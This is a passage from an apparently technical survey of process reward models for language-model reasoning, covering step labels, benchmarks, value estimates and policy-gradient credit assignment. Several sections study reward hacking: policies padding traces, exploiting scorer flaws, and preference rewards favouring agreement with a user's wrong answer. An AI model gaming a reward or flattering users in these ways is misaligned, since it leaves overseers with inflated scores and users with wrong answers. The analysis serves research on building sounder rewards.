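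Suppose a model is adding up the primes below 20 and $N=8$. After the correct list of primes, seven continuations reach 77 and one makes an addition error, so the share that reach the correct answer is 0.875. After a list that also includes 1, seven continuations reach 78 and one corrects the mistake and reaches 77, so the share is 0.125.

The developer can train on the share itself, called a soft label, or turn it into a yes or no, called a hard label. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues counted a step as correct if any of its eight continuations reached the right answer. By that rule, the list with the extra 1 is correct because one continuation repaired the error. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses soft labels, so a step with a share near 0.5 influences training less than one with a share near 0 or 1.

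Sampling only eight continuations can also mislabel a valid step. If a valid step leads to the right answer 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability $0.9^8\approx 0.43$, and the hard label is then wrong. More continuations would help, but eight per step already take a lot of compute. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a setup with 15 solutions per question and 8 continuations from each intermediate step. If each solution has seven such steps, one question needs 840 continuations.

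Because only the first error matters, a binary search can find it with fewer tests than checking every step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM does this. The method tests a wrong solution at its midpoint. If some continuation from there still succeeds, the search moves to the later half, and otherwise to the earlier half. A 16-step solution then needs about four tests instead of sixteen. The method assumes that no continuation recovers from an error.

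### A valid step and a promising step

Sampling more continuations would give a more precise estimate of the share that finish correctly, but that share still wouldn't measure whether the step is valid. Validity depends on the problem and the steps so far, while the share also depends on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model might finish correctly nine times in ten from a step where a weak model succeeds once in ten, even though the step is equally valid in both cases.

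A wrong step can have a high share of successful continuations. The model may repair the mistake later, as in the example above, or a second mistake may cancel it. The faulty list of primes discussed earlier still adds up to 77, so almost every continuation from it will succeed, and the continuation label will mark the list as correct even though it includes 9.

A valid step can have a share near zero. One problem in Lightman and colleagues' paper is to simplify $\tan 100^\circ+4\sin 100^\circ$, which their solution-writing model did correctly in 0.1% of attempts. A correct solution opens with the true and sensible observation that 100 degrees is not a special angle, so the problem will need trigonometric identities. But if this step barely changes the model's chance of success, all eight continuations will fail 99% of the time, and the hard label will mark the step as an error. Some valid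 steps even make success impossible. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player can make the puzzle impossible to finish by legally pushing a box into a corner.

The share is a reasonable basis for a progress score, but using it as a label for validity causes a problem. Developers who do this train the scorer to predict whether a solution will succeed, while its users expect it to check whether each step is valid.

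### Testing whether a scorer finds the error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a scorer can identify the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. It contains 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. The scorer's F1 is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must find the exact step, and its accuracy on fully correct ones. A scorer that approves everything gets zero. On olympiad-level problems, a scorer that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of continuation labels, did little better. It passed 95.0% of the correct solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors, for an F1 of 7.7.

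Zhang, Zheng and colleagues then compared scorers trained on different sources of labels. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with continuations and once with a language model that judged each step, and trained a scorer on each set of labels. They trained a third scorer on PRM800K. The table gives each scorer's F1 on all of ProcessBench and on its easiest and hardest parts, and the share of final answers that were right when the scorer chose among eight solutions.

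| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench | Grade-school part | Hardest olympiad part | Right answer, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Continuation labels did best on easy problems and worst on hard ones. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that 3.5% of solutions with right answers contained a wrong step in the grade-school part, compared with 51.8% in the hardest part. When wrong steps often lead to right answers, the share of continuations that reach a right answer is a poor guide to whether a step is right.

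The order reverses in the last column. Choosing by final answer favours a scorer that predicts final answers. The team found that many existing scorers gave their lowest score to the line with the final answer, so in practice they were scoring the answer. But the reversal is small, and none of the three scorers beat a majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time. The comparison with human labels is also less controlled than the other comparison, because PRM800K contains different solutions.

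The team recovered much of the loss by keeping only solutions where the continuation labels and the judge's labels put the first error at the same step, about 40% of the total. A scorer trained on this subset clearly beat the one trained on all the continuation labels and matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. In a larger filtered dataset, hard labels also did much better than soft ones, as expected if the aim is to learn a yes-or-no property.

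### Labels from proof checkers and planners

When a problem has a formal description, programs can label the steps of a solution exactly. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) includes a four-line proof that "A implies that B implies A" is always true. Each line is either an assumption or the result of applying a named rule to earlier lines, so a program can check every step without judging whether it sounds plausible. Most traces are ordinary prose that must first be translated into formal steps, and the translation can introduce errors.

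Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, avoid translating traces by starting from formal problems. They use puzzles and logistics tasks written in a planning language, which specifies what each action requires and what it changes. A planning program finds the shortest solution and grades other possible actions. Templates then turn the actions into English sentences. This process produced 984,974 graded steps from 14,714 problems.

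| Grade | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rules do not allow it in the current state |
| 0.25 | Allowed, but the goal can no longer be reached |
| 0.5 | Allowed, but the best plan must now return to an earlier state |
| 0.75 | Allowed, but not part of any shortest plan |
| 1 | Part of a shortest plan |

Only the grade of 0 marks an invalid step. The other four grades rank valid steps by how much they help reach the goal, so the dataset's categories distinguish validity from progress, but its numerical scale combines them. A scorer trained on these numbers will give a valid step that leads nowhere nearly as low a score as an invalid one.

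The benefit of adding the planning data depends on what the scorer has already learned. Adding it to Math-Shepherd raised the average ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.0, while adding it to PRM800K raised the average from 60.6 to 62.9. A strong existing scorer barely improved, from 73.5 to 73.6. It gained more outside mathematics, where its average on a test covering biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic rose from 28.2 to 31.8. Precise labels from puzzles therefore transfer to ordinary reasoning, but they add little in mathematics to scorers that already have good labels.

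### Scorers that write a critique first

A classifier must judge a step in one pass over the text, whereas a critique-based scorer first writes out an analysis of the step, such as a recalculation or a check against the question. Training it requires examples of good analysis as well as correct labels. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) produced the analyses by inserting known errors into mathematics solutions and having a stronger model explain what was wrong. They then used reinforcement learning on difficult cases from PRM800K.

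One scorer checks each step for internal errors and against the original question, the earlier steps and the later steps. Reading the later steps helps because reasoning models often try an approach that fails and use the failure to find a better one. A scorer that reads only up to the current step may mark the failed attempt as the first error. Scoring without the later steps put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases, compared with 15.7% when they were included.

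The later steps also bring back the ambiguity of continuation labels, since a step can now pass because it led to a good result. Using them requires the developer to finish generating a trace before scoring a step in it.

On ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter version of this scorer reached an average F1 of 75.8. Two earlier critique-based scorers with seven billion parameters, GenPRM and R-PRM, reached 74.3 and 70.4. The strong scorer that Pisano and Navigli started from, a classifier of the same size that writes no critique, reached 73.5. Written critiques are not clearly better than good labels on this test, but they give developers an objection they can read and dispute.

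In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to score steps without step annotations. They use models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. They treat concentrated, steady routing as a sign of confidence and train a scorer to predict it. Across 30 combinations of model and task, this scorer matched or beat one trained on continuation labels. But they tested whether the model improved its answer by rewriting from the lowest-scoring step, and the best place to restart may not be the first error.

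Results on locating errors are mixed. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a scorer trained without step labels that beats a language-model judge by 8 to 14 F1 points on the parts of ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low F1 for a scorer trained on automatically guessed labels and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this test. Scorers that learn step values from final labels alone belong with the progress scores in the next section.

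### Where step scorers stand in 2026

Specialised step scorers have improved a good deal since ProcessBench appeared, but general language models score higher. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 step scorers alongside general models prompted to find the first error. The best step scorer, a 72-billion-parameter model that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues released in 2025, reached 78.3 on ProcessBench. Google's Gemini-3.8-flash reached 84.4 when it could reason before answering.

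The gap is much wider outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues collected 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic, and had three annotators look for the first error in each. The same two models averaged 37.4 and 64.4 on these. Most of the step scorers had trained only on mathematics. An eight-billion-parameter scorer with broader training averaged 34.1, close to the much larger mathematics-only scorer.

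The two groups also fail differently. On flawed solutions, the four best step scorers missed the first error 52.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the four best general models. The general models more often flagged a correct earlier step (28.6% against 22.7%). Step scorers were weakest on false background knowledge, which can be stated fluently and without a faulty calculation. They missed 67.2% of these errors. If a developer used one of these scorers as a reward in science or logic, more than half of the errors could go unpenalised.

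*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the individual actions of agents, which act by calling tools such as search engines. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, with reasoning turned on, judged 81.6% of steps correctly and located the first error in 65.8% of cases. The best openly available model judged 68.5% of steps correctly.

### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

The DeepSeek team tried process reward models early in developing DeepSeek-R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which charts how research projects developed, records their reasons. Outside narrow subjects, the team had trouble defining a small step, and it also struggled to check whether any single step was right. The team also wrote that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires a pipeline for retraining the scorer.

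Later work supports the objection about steps. While building ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions used blank lines to cut the reasoning into incomplete fragments, and others packed several inferences into one paragraph. They had a language model insert new breaks before annotators saw the text. That works for a fixed test, but during training the policy writes the line breaks, so it can change how much reasoning each score covers.

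Step scorers now find most errors in mathematics but do badly in science and logic. People also struggle to judge hard material. ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level training and could see reference solutions, yet in the hardest part, the first three to review each flawed solution agreed only 47.8% of the time. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed.

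Reward hacking is the most serious objection, because it could defeat a scorer that does well on every fixed test. One way this can happen is that the scorer rewards steps that sound right but are wrong, so the policy writes more of them. Lightman and colleagues show a solution about two people exchanging coloured balls, which argues that there are five colours and therefore five ways to exchange balls of the same colour. Their scorer accepted this step, although the true count is twice that.

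A policy can also raise its reward by padding. The preferred scoring rule for PRM800K counts neutral steps as correct, so a policy can surround one doubtful inference with many safe remarks, which is especially effective if the reward is a sum over steps. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that averaging step scores worked better than summing them, and attributes this to the sum's bias towards longer traces. Its method still increased the number of steps, so the paper checked that selecting for more steps alone did not explain the gain.

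In both cases the average step score can rise during training while the share of right answers stays flat or falls. Developers can watch for this by plotting the two together. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can exploit systematic flaws in step scorers, but this is a general caution drawn from earlier work. The best-known curve of this kind, in *DeepSeek-R1*, comes from the helpfulness reward discussed in the previous section, so it shows what can happen with a learned reward but doesn't test a step scorer. The team's word "inevitably" is a judgement from experience that the curve cannot establish.

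One response is to keep updating the scorer as the policy changes, so that new tricks soon enter its training data. This requires a steady supply of labels that are easy to produce. PRIME, a method from 2025, gets them from the final answers of the policy's latest solutions. Updating does not guarantee improvement. In their small simulation, Lightman and colleagues repeatedly retrained the scorer that selected solutions for labelling, but the process became unstable and the final scorers were no better.

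*Beyond Correctness* uses step scores more cautiously, to filter training samples, keeping those where the quality of the steps agrees with the answer check. The scorer influences which solutions the policy learns from, but the answer check still decides which count as successes. This limits what a policy can gain by fooling the scorer, though a solution with a fluent but wrong step can still pass both tests if its final answer is right.

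Critiques and planning labels mainly address the difficulty of judging steps. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report gains in finding errors and in guiding a search through possible solutions, while Pisano and Navigli report gains only in finding errors. Neither kind of test shows how well the scorer works when a policy trains against it. For planning problems, a developer could avoid the learned scorer and use the planning program to grade the policy's actions directly. That would remove the scorer's blind spots, but only for tasks that someone has already written in a formal language.

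## Scoring how a line of reasoning develops

Step-correctness labels mark whether each step is correct by the rules of its subject. Other trajectory signals track how the expected final reward changes as the policy writes the trace. A developer can build such a signal from any final reward, including a preference reward, so a score that changes line by line need not be based on an assessment of the lines themselves.

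### Value and progress

The value of an unfinished response is the final reward to expect if the policy continues from there. For a prompt $x$ and the first $k$ steps of a response, $y_{\le k}$:

$$V_k=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{\le k}\big]$$

The expectation averages over everything the policy $\pi$ might write next. Once the response is finished, nothing is left to average over and the value equals the reward. A progress score is the difference between two successive values:

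$$d_k=V_k-V_{k-1},\qquad r(x,y)=V_0+\sum_k d_k$$

The second equation shows that progress scores divide the final reward among the steps, after subtracting what the policy could expect at the start.

In the earlier example, a model adds up the primes below 20 and earns a reward of 1 for answering 77. It reached 77 in 87.5% of continuations from the correct list and in 12.5% from a list that also included 1. If it writes the correct list two times in three and the faulty one otherwise, the value before the list is 0.625. The correct list then earns a progress score of +0.25, and the faulty list earns −0.5.

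Weighted by how often each list occurs, these two scores cancel exactly. The same is true at every point in every response, as long as the values are correct and the policy samples from itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V_{k+1}\mid x,y_{\le k}\big]=V_k$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The property holds because $V_k$ already averages over the possible next steps. If the next value were higher on average, the current one would be too low. The value can still jump sharply, but nobody can predict the direction from the text so far.

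This gives developers a simple check on a model meant to estimate value. Over many sampled responses, the average change in estimated value at each position should be close to zero. The samples must come from the policy whose value is being estimated, because a search that keeps the best of several candidate steps will push the values up. They must also include failures, since values rise over responses that end well.

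### What a temporal-difference loss enforces

A model can learn values in two standard ways. The Monte Carlo loss compares each prediction with the final reward, and the temporal-difference loss compares it with the next prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MC}}=\sum_k\big(V_k-r\big)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}=\sum_k\big(V_k-\mathrm{sg}[V_{k+1}]\big)^2$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ holds the later prediction fixed, so training moves the earlier prediction towards the later one and not the reverse. At the last step, the target is the reward.

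A squared error is smallest, on average, when the prediction equals the mean of its targets. After the faulty list of primes, one continuation in eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, so the Monte Carlo loss is lowest when the prediction is 0.125. The temporal-difference loss leads to the same prediction in stages. The last predictions are trained to match the reward, the ones before them are trained to match the average of the last predictions, and so on back to the prompt. In effect, the loss enforces the martingale property one step at a time. Its targets are less noisy than final rewards because they depend on one further step rather than the whole continuation, but they are wrong until the later predictions become accurate.

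Neighbouring predictions can agree without being informative. A model that outputs 0.5 at every step has no temporal-difference error until the last one, where its prediction is compared with the reward. What the scores measure therefore depends on that final target. Developers can use the same loss with step labels, answer checks or preferences, and get three similar-looking signals that measure different things.

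### A preference model that scores every token

An ordinary preference reward model produces a number at every token, but its training uses only the last one. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains the earlier numbers to predict the last. The method, temporally coherent reward modelling, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds two terms for each response in a pair:

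$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+0.01\sum_{k<K}\big(r_k-\mathrm{sg}[r_K]\big)^2+0.1\sum_{k<K}\big(r_k-\mathrm{sg}[r_{k+1}]\big)^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the output at token $k$ and $r_K$ is the score of the finished response. The first added term, which the paper calls lookahead consistency, has the form of the Monte Carlo loss, and the second, called smoothness, has the form of the temporal-difference loss. Both use the model's own score for the finished response as the final target, and the Bradley-Terry loss fits that score to people's choices.

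Nikulkov proves that the first term is smallest when each intermediate score equals the expected final score, and that minimising the second term backwards from the end produces a martingale. The second result depends on the stop-gradient. Without it, the best score at each token would be halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, which would spread a sudden drop over neighbouring tokens.

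The training data was a public set of 80,000 preference pairs, with a tenth held back for testing. To check whether the intermediate scores were informative, Nikulkov cut both responses in each test pair at the halfway point and measured how often the model scored the preferred response higher.

| Starting model | Half seen, ordinary | Half seen, new method | Whole response, ordinary | Whole response, new method |
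|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

The ordinary models did little better than chance on half a response. The new ones did better at every size, though only slightly at 1.7 billion parameters, and kept their accuracy on whole responses. With the Llama model, lookahead alone reached 77.9% at the weight shown above and smoothness alone reached 61.1%, so the two terms work better together. A model can score well on half a response without finding mistakes, because the first half already shows the tone, the format and often the approach, all of which raters care about.

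The scores also only approximate values. When an intermediate score was high, the final score tended to be higher still, so those intermediate scores were too low. Correct values would show no such pattern. The expectation is also over continuations like those in the training data, and a particular policy may write different ones.

One response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers began correctly but had 10 in place of 8: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34. The ordinary model's scores jumped around throughout. The new model's score fell sharply at the 10, then partly recovered over the remaining numbers, which were correct. In another version, the score fell when a correct list continued to an eleventh number.

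The recovery makes sense for a value, because each correct number makes a mostly correct list more likely. A step-validity score might behave differently. A checker that tests whether each number is the sum of the two before it would also mark the 13 as wrong, since 5 and 10 make 15.

The second example asked for the capital of Italy. "Rome" received the highest score. For "It is Rome", the score dropped during the first two words and rose again at the name. Nothing is wrong with "It is", so the drop reflects a preference for direct answers. The Fibonacci error and these harmless words both lower the score, and the score alone does not show which drop is a mistake.

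### A step-by-step signal made of preferences

A signal can score a reasoning trace token by token and still, as in RLHF, reflect only preferences about finished responses. Each intermediate score is a prediction of approval for the finished response, so each progress score is a change in that prediction. The labels used to train such predictors usually come from people, a prompted language model, or both.

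In the earlier example of the user who counts 1 as a prime, agreeing with the wrong total scores 0.41 more than correcting it, and the policy agrees 30% of the time. If a correction scores 0, the value before the response takes a side is 0.12. If the response then points out that 1 is not prime, a correction becomes almost certain and the value falls to 0. That true and useful sentence gets a progress score of −0.12, while a sentence endorsing the user's total gets about +0.28. Scoring more often therefore applies the raters' bias earlier in the text but doesn't remove it.

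On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the version that Nikulkov trained on preference pairs scored 23.7. Another version, trained on mathematics traces labelled by whether the final answer was right, scored 44.9. The paper highlights this second result, which did not depend on human preferences. The 72-billion-parameter step scorer from the previous section scored 78.3.

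Size does not explain most of that gap, since a scorer from the same family as the large one reached 73.5 with seven billion parameters, while Nikulkov's model has eight billion. But step labels don't guarantee a better result, as two step-trained scorers built on the same Llama model as the new method reached only 28.4 and 26.6. Models can therefore learn something about where errors lie from final-answer labels. In this comparison, they learned more from those labels than from some step labels, but much less than from the best ones.

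Nikulkov cautions that the score measures the expected outcome after continuation, not the quality of the prefix. This is true of every value estimate, so here too a promising step may not be a valid one.

A value model can be useful even when it doesn't change what the policy is rewarded for. PPO already needs one to judge whether a reward was better than expected. Nikulkov used one frozen model to provide both the rewards and the value estimates, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. In a variant that added a small trainable component for the value estimates, a language-model judge preferred the resulting policy in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary PPO policy in 34.3%. The reward in these runs was still a single preference score for the finished response.

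### The chance that a trace is still on track

Conditional reward modelling replaces the expected reward with a running estimate of whether the trace has gone wrong beyond repair. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, define a wrong state as one from which the trace can no longer reach the right answer. Their model predicts $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ enters such a state if no earlier step did. The probability that the trace is still on track, and the reward for each step, follow from it:

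$$S_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-h_k),\qquad r_t=\log(1-h_t)=\log S_t-\log S_{t-1}$$

A step with a 2% risk costs 0.02, and one with a 90% risk costs 2.30. The score for a whole trace is the same kind of product that Lightman and colleagues used to rank solutions. They trained each step's score on its own label and multiplied afterwards, whereas conditional reward modelling trains the product directly. If a training solution has the right answer, the loss pushes $S_T$, the product over all $T$ steps, towards 1. If the answer is wrong, the loss pushes $S_T$ towards 0 and also asks the model to place the failure at the labelled step $z$:

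$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}=-\log S_T,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}=-\log(1-S_T)-\log\Big[h_z\prod_{t<z}(1-h_t)\Big]$$

The reward is a difference between successive scores, but $S_t$ is not a value in the sense defined above, because it includes only the risks in the steps already written and not the risks ahead. Ten steps with a 2% risk each take $S_t$ from 1 down to 0.82, whereas a value that included those risks from the start would have begun at 0.82. $S_t$ can therefore only fall, and the martingale property rules out this kind of predictable drift.

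$S_t$ also does not measure validity. The training treats every solution with a correct final answer as having no wrong states, so the faulty list of primes that still adds up to 77 would count as sound.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained their scorer on the continuation labels in Math-Shepherd, then used it to train a seven-billion-parameter policy without checking answers during that training. The policy solved 77.8% of MATH500 problems, compared with 71.6% for a policy trained with an ordinary process reward model and 76.2% for one trained on answer checks alone. On AIME 2024, the three policies scored 43.3%, 10.0% and 30.0%, respectively. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 43.3% is 13 correct answers, and adding answer checks to the new reward lowered that to 10. The pattern across six benchmarks is better evidence than any one of these gaps.

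The ordinary process reward model showed a familiar failure: its reward rose while accuracy fell and the responses became repetitive. The new reward did not produce this failure, and the team attributes this to the link between step scores and the outcome. The sign of the reward may matter too. Since $r_t$ is never positive, padding a response with harmless sentences cannot raise its total reward.

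The scorer's accuracy depended heavily on the step labels. The team removed the term that locates the first error and kept the labels for final answers. When the scorer then chose among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem, its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% that a majority vote achieved. Using a tenth of the error locations raised it to 47.6%. "Without verifiable rewards" therefore means that the policy's training needed no answer key, although the scorer had already learned from one.

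### What training made more likely

Progress is harder to score for agents because part of what happens next is outside their control. An agent may be right to search for a flight and still learn that no seats are left. The value of its situation then falls, and a progress score that compares the situation before and after the search would penalize the search for the lack of seats.

The advantage avoids this by averaging over the possible replies. It compares the reward to expect after an action with the reward to expect before it, whatever the environment then returns. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show that a developer can calculate it from two models that already exist. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy $\pi^*$ raises the probability of each action $a$ in a situation $s$ according to its advantage, so the formula can be solved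 for the advantage:

$$A(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

Oh and colleagues apply the implicit score from direct preference optimisation to each token instead of each response, and call the result the progress advantage. A token gets a high score if reinforcement learning made it much more likely. They use the progress advantage to judge finished runs, not to train a policy.

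In the main test, an agent attempted each task eight times and the score picked one attempt. Across four benchmarks of tool use, online shopping and customer service, the chosen attempts succeeded 38.8% of the time for a small Gemma model and 62.1% for a Qwen model, compared with 33.1% and 54.7% for attempts chosen at random. The best separately trained scorer was barely better than random choice, at 33.6% and 54.9%. On one benchmark, however, a single attempt without random sampling beat the selected attempt for both models. The team also chose how to combine token scores separately for each task, although a fixed choice still beat the alternatives.

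The formula depends on two assumptions that may not hold in these experiments. The first is that the trained model is close to the best policy for its reward, which outsiders can seldom check. The second is that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which reinforcement learning started. Companies rarely release that model, so the team usually substituted an earlier base model, and the ratio then also reflects any fine-tuning done in between. In a controlled test on 64 Sokoban puzzles, with 128 attempts at each, choosing by score found a successful attempt for every puzzle when the score used the true starting model, but beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points when it used the base model.

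The progress advantage also favours actions that lead to whatever the original training rewarded, whether correct answers or approval. Most released models were trained on a mixture of rewards that outsiders cannot separate, so two models could score the same action differently for reasons unrelated to progress on the task.

### Do neighbouring steps belong together?

Coherence scores look at the relation between steps instead of the expected result. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, convert each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then compare a step with the one before it, and with a set $\mathcal{N}$ of steps from unrelated traces:

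$$c_t=\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s_{t-1},s_t)/\tau}}{\sum_{s'\in\mathcal{N}}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(s_{t-1},s')/\tau}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity of two embeddings, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the score. A step scores well if it resembles its predecessor more than the unrelated steps do.

This captures changes of subject better than it captures logic. The additions that follow the faulty list of primes all involve the same numbers, so they would probably score well, while a step that abandons a failing method for a better one might score badly. Zou and colleagues observe that reasoning models' traces often double back and try other paths, so this is a practical concern.

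Each step gets a score for coherence, a score for similarity to the corresponding step of the final response, and a score for soundness from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The combined score gives more weight to whichever of the three is highest. For example, a step with 0.9 for coherence, 0.8 for similarity and 0.1 for soundness has a plain average of 0.60 but a weighted average of 0.71. A step that is fluent and relevant but wrong therefore loses less than it would under equal weights.

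A fourth score covers the whole trace. A language model summarises the strategy, another model tries to solve the problem using that strategy, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed. The scorer learns to predict all four scores. When Zou and colleagues added its output to an answer-checking reward, a seven-billion-parameter policy reached 77.2% on MATH500, compared with 73.6% with the answer-checking reward alone and 74.8% when they added a conventional step scorer instead.

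These experiments test the whole combination, so the gain could come from GPT-4o's judgements or from the solved problems. A related test suggests that the solved problems matter a good deal. The team used the scorer to select training examples and varied the weight of the whole-trace score. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased the resulting model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 6.7% to 33.3%. AIME 2025 is a tiny set, but accuracy on MATH500 also rose, from 81.2% to 84.8%.

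### Consistent from the first step, and wrong

The last kind of signal asks whether a trace keeps pointing to its own conclusion. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, use it to train a policy with no answer key, no human labels and no separate reward model. They sample 16 solutions to a problem and collect the different final answers. After every step of each solution, they measure how likely the policy finds each of those answers. Counting the bare prompt as state 0, a solution with $T$ states gets two scores:

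$$\mathrm{Con}=\frac{\text{number of states where its own answer is likeliest}}{T},\qquad \mathrm{Vol}=\frac{\text{last state where another answer is likelier}}{T}$$

In a solution with five states, numbered 0 to 4, consistency is 0.6 and volatility is 0.2 if the solution's own answer leads from state 2 onwards. If that answer leads everywhere except at state 3, consistency rises to 0.8, but volatility also rises, to 0.6, because the exception comes late.

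Solutions with the same final answer share one reward. The method turns each solution into an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility, and takes the length of the average arrow:

$$r=\frac{1}{G}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathrm{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i\big)\right\|$$

where $G$ is the number of solutions in the group. The paper presents this as a reward for high consistency and low volatility, but the length of an average arrow depends only on how much the angles differ. Two solutions with a consistency of 0.6 earn 0.6 if both have a volatility of 0.1, and they also earn 0.6 if both have a volatility of 0.9. The formula penalises disagreement about volatility within a group, not volatility itself, so consistency carries most of the signal.

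The reward worked about as well as checking answers. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 68.2% of MATH500 after training with the reward, compared with 67.4% after training with a standard algorithm and an answer key. A Llama model of similar size solved 51.2% with the reward and 51.8% with the answer key. Consistency was also much higher in correct solutions, averaging 0.818 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.236 in incorrect ones.

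This kind of reward can fail when a model is confidently wrong from the first step. Suppose 12 of 16 solutions count 1 as a prime and proceed directly to 78, while the other four start with the same mistake but correct it halfway and reach 77. Consistency is nearly perfect for the first group and about half for the second. Before any separate bonus for exploration, the reward is therefore higher for the wrong answer, and it penalises the correct solutions for changing course.

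The MMLU averages are evidence that highly consistent wrong solutions are uncommon, since wrong solutions had an average consistency of 0.236 with a standard deviation of 0.087. But the analysis covers only problems on which the sampled answers differed, so it leaves out the clearest cases of confident error, where the model gave the same wrong answer every time. In those cases, every solution has a consistency of 1 because there is only one answer to compare. If the algorithm compares solutions only within each problem, the equal rewards cancel and the policy learns nothing, but if it compares them across problems, it reinforces the mistake.

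Zhang, Yao and colleagues reply that entirely wrong answers may receive no net reinforcement, because their intermediate states have low consistency. This reply restates the average pattern without testing the exceptions. Their convergence proof doesn't resolve the question either, because it assumes that the reward is highest for a good answer and is seldom wrong about an incorrect solution.

Their training curves are more helpful, showing that the reward kept identifying correct answers reliably, and more steadily than a reward based on majority vote, which can lock a policy into its most frequent answer. Yet the final scores were only slightly higher than those of one such method, at 68.2% against 67.8% for the Qwen model and 51.2% against 51.0% for the Llama model, possibly because the two rewards overlap. An answer that the policy reaches often usually also has a high probability under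 the policy before it writes anything, so common answers start with an advantage in consistency.

The paper illustrates the weakness of majority voting with a model that answers 0 to every mathematics problem and so wins every vote. That model would also be perfectly consistent. The exploration bonus is meant to keep solutions varied, but it rewards unlikely text whether or not it is right. A value model trained on checked answers would give the same consistent trace a score near zero, because the value model's final target comes from outside the policy.

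## How scores change the model

A score affects the policy only when a training algorithm uses it to change the policy's parameters. The algorithm determines which parts of a trace get credit or blame, so the same scores can have different effects under different algorithms. Some step-by-step signals add up to just the final reward.

### From a score to an update

Most reinforcement learning for language models follows a policy gradient, an estimate of how small changes in the parameters would alter the expected reward. For a response with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$:

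$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{m}A_j\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j};\theta)\Big]$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient on the right makes token $y_j$ more likely. The update multiplies this gradient by the advantage $A_j$, so the token becomes more likely in that context if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An advantage further from zero produces a larger change.

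When the only reward comes at the end, the simplest choice is to give every token the same advantage, which is the final reward minus a baseline $b(x)$, usually the reward expected for that prompt. The alternative is a separate advantage for each step, such as its progress score:

$$A_j=r(x,y)-b(x)\ \text{ for every token},\qquad\text{or}\qquad A_j=V_k-V_{k-1}\ \text{ for every token in step } k$$

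If the values are correct, both choices produce the same update on average. To see why, note that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so any changes in them must add up to zero. Subtracting a number that depends only on the earlier text therefore leaves the average update as it was:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_j\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{y_j}\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

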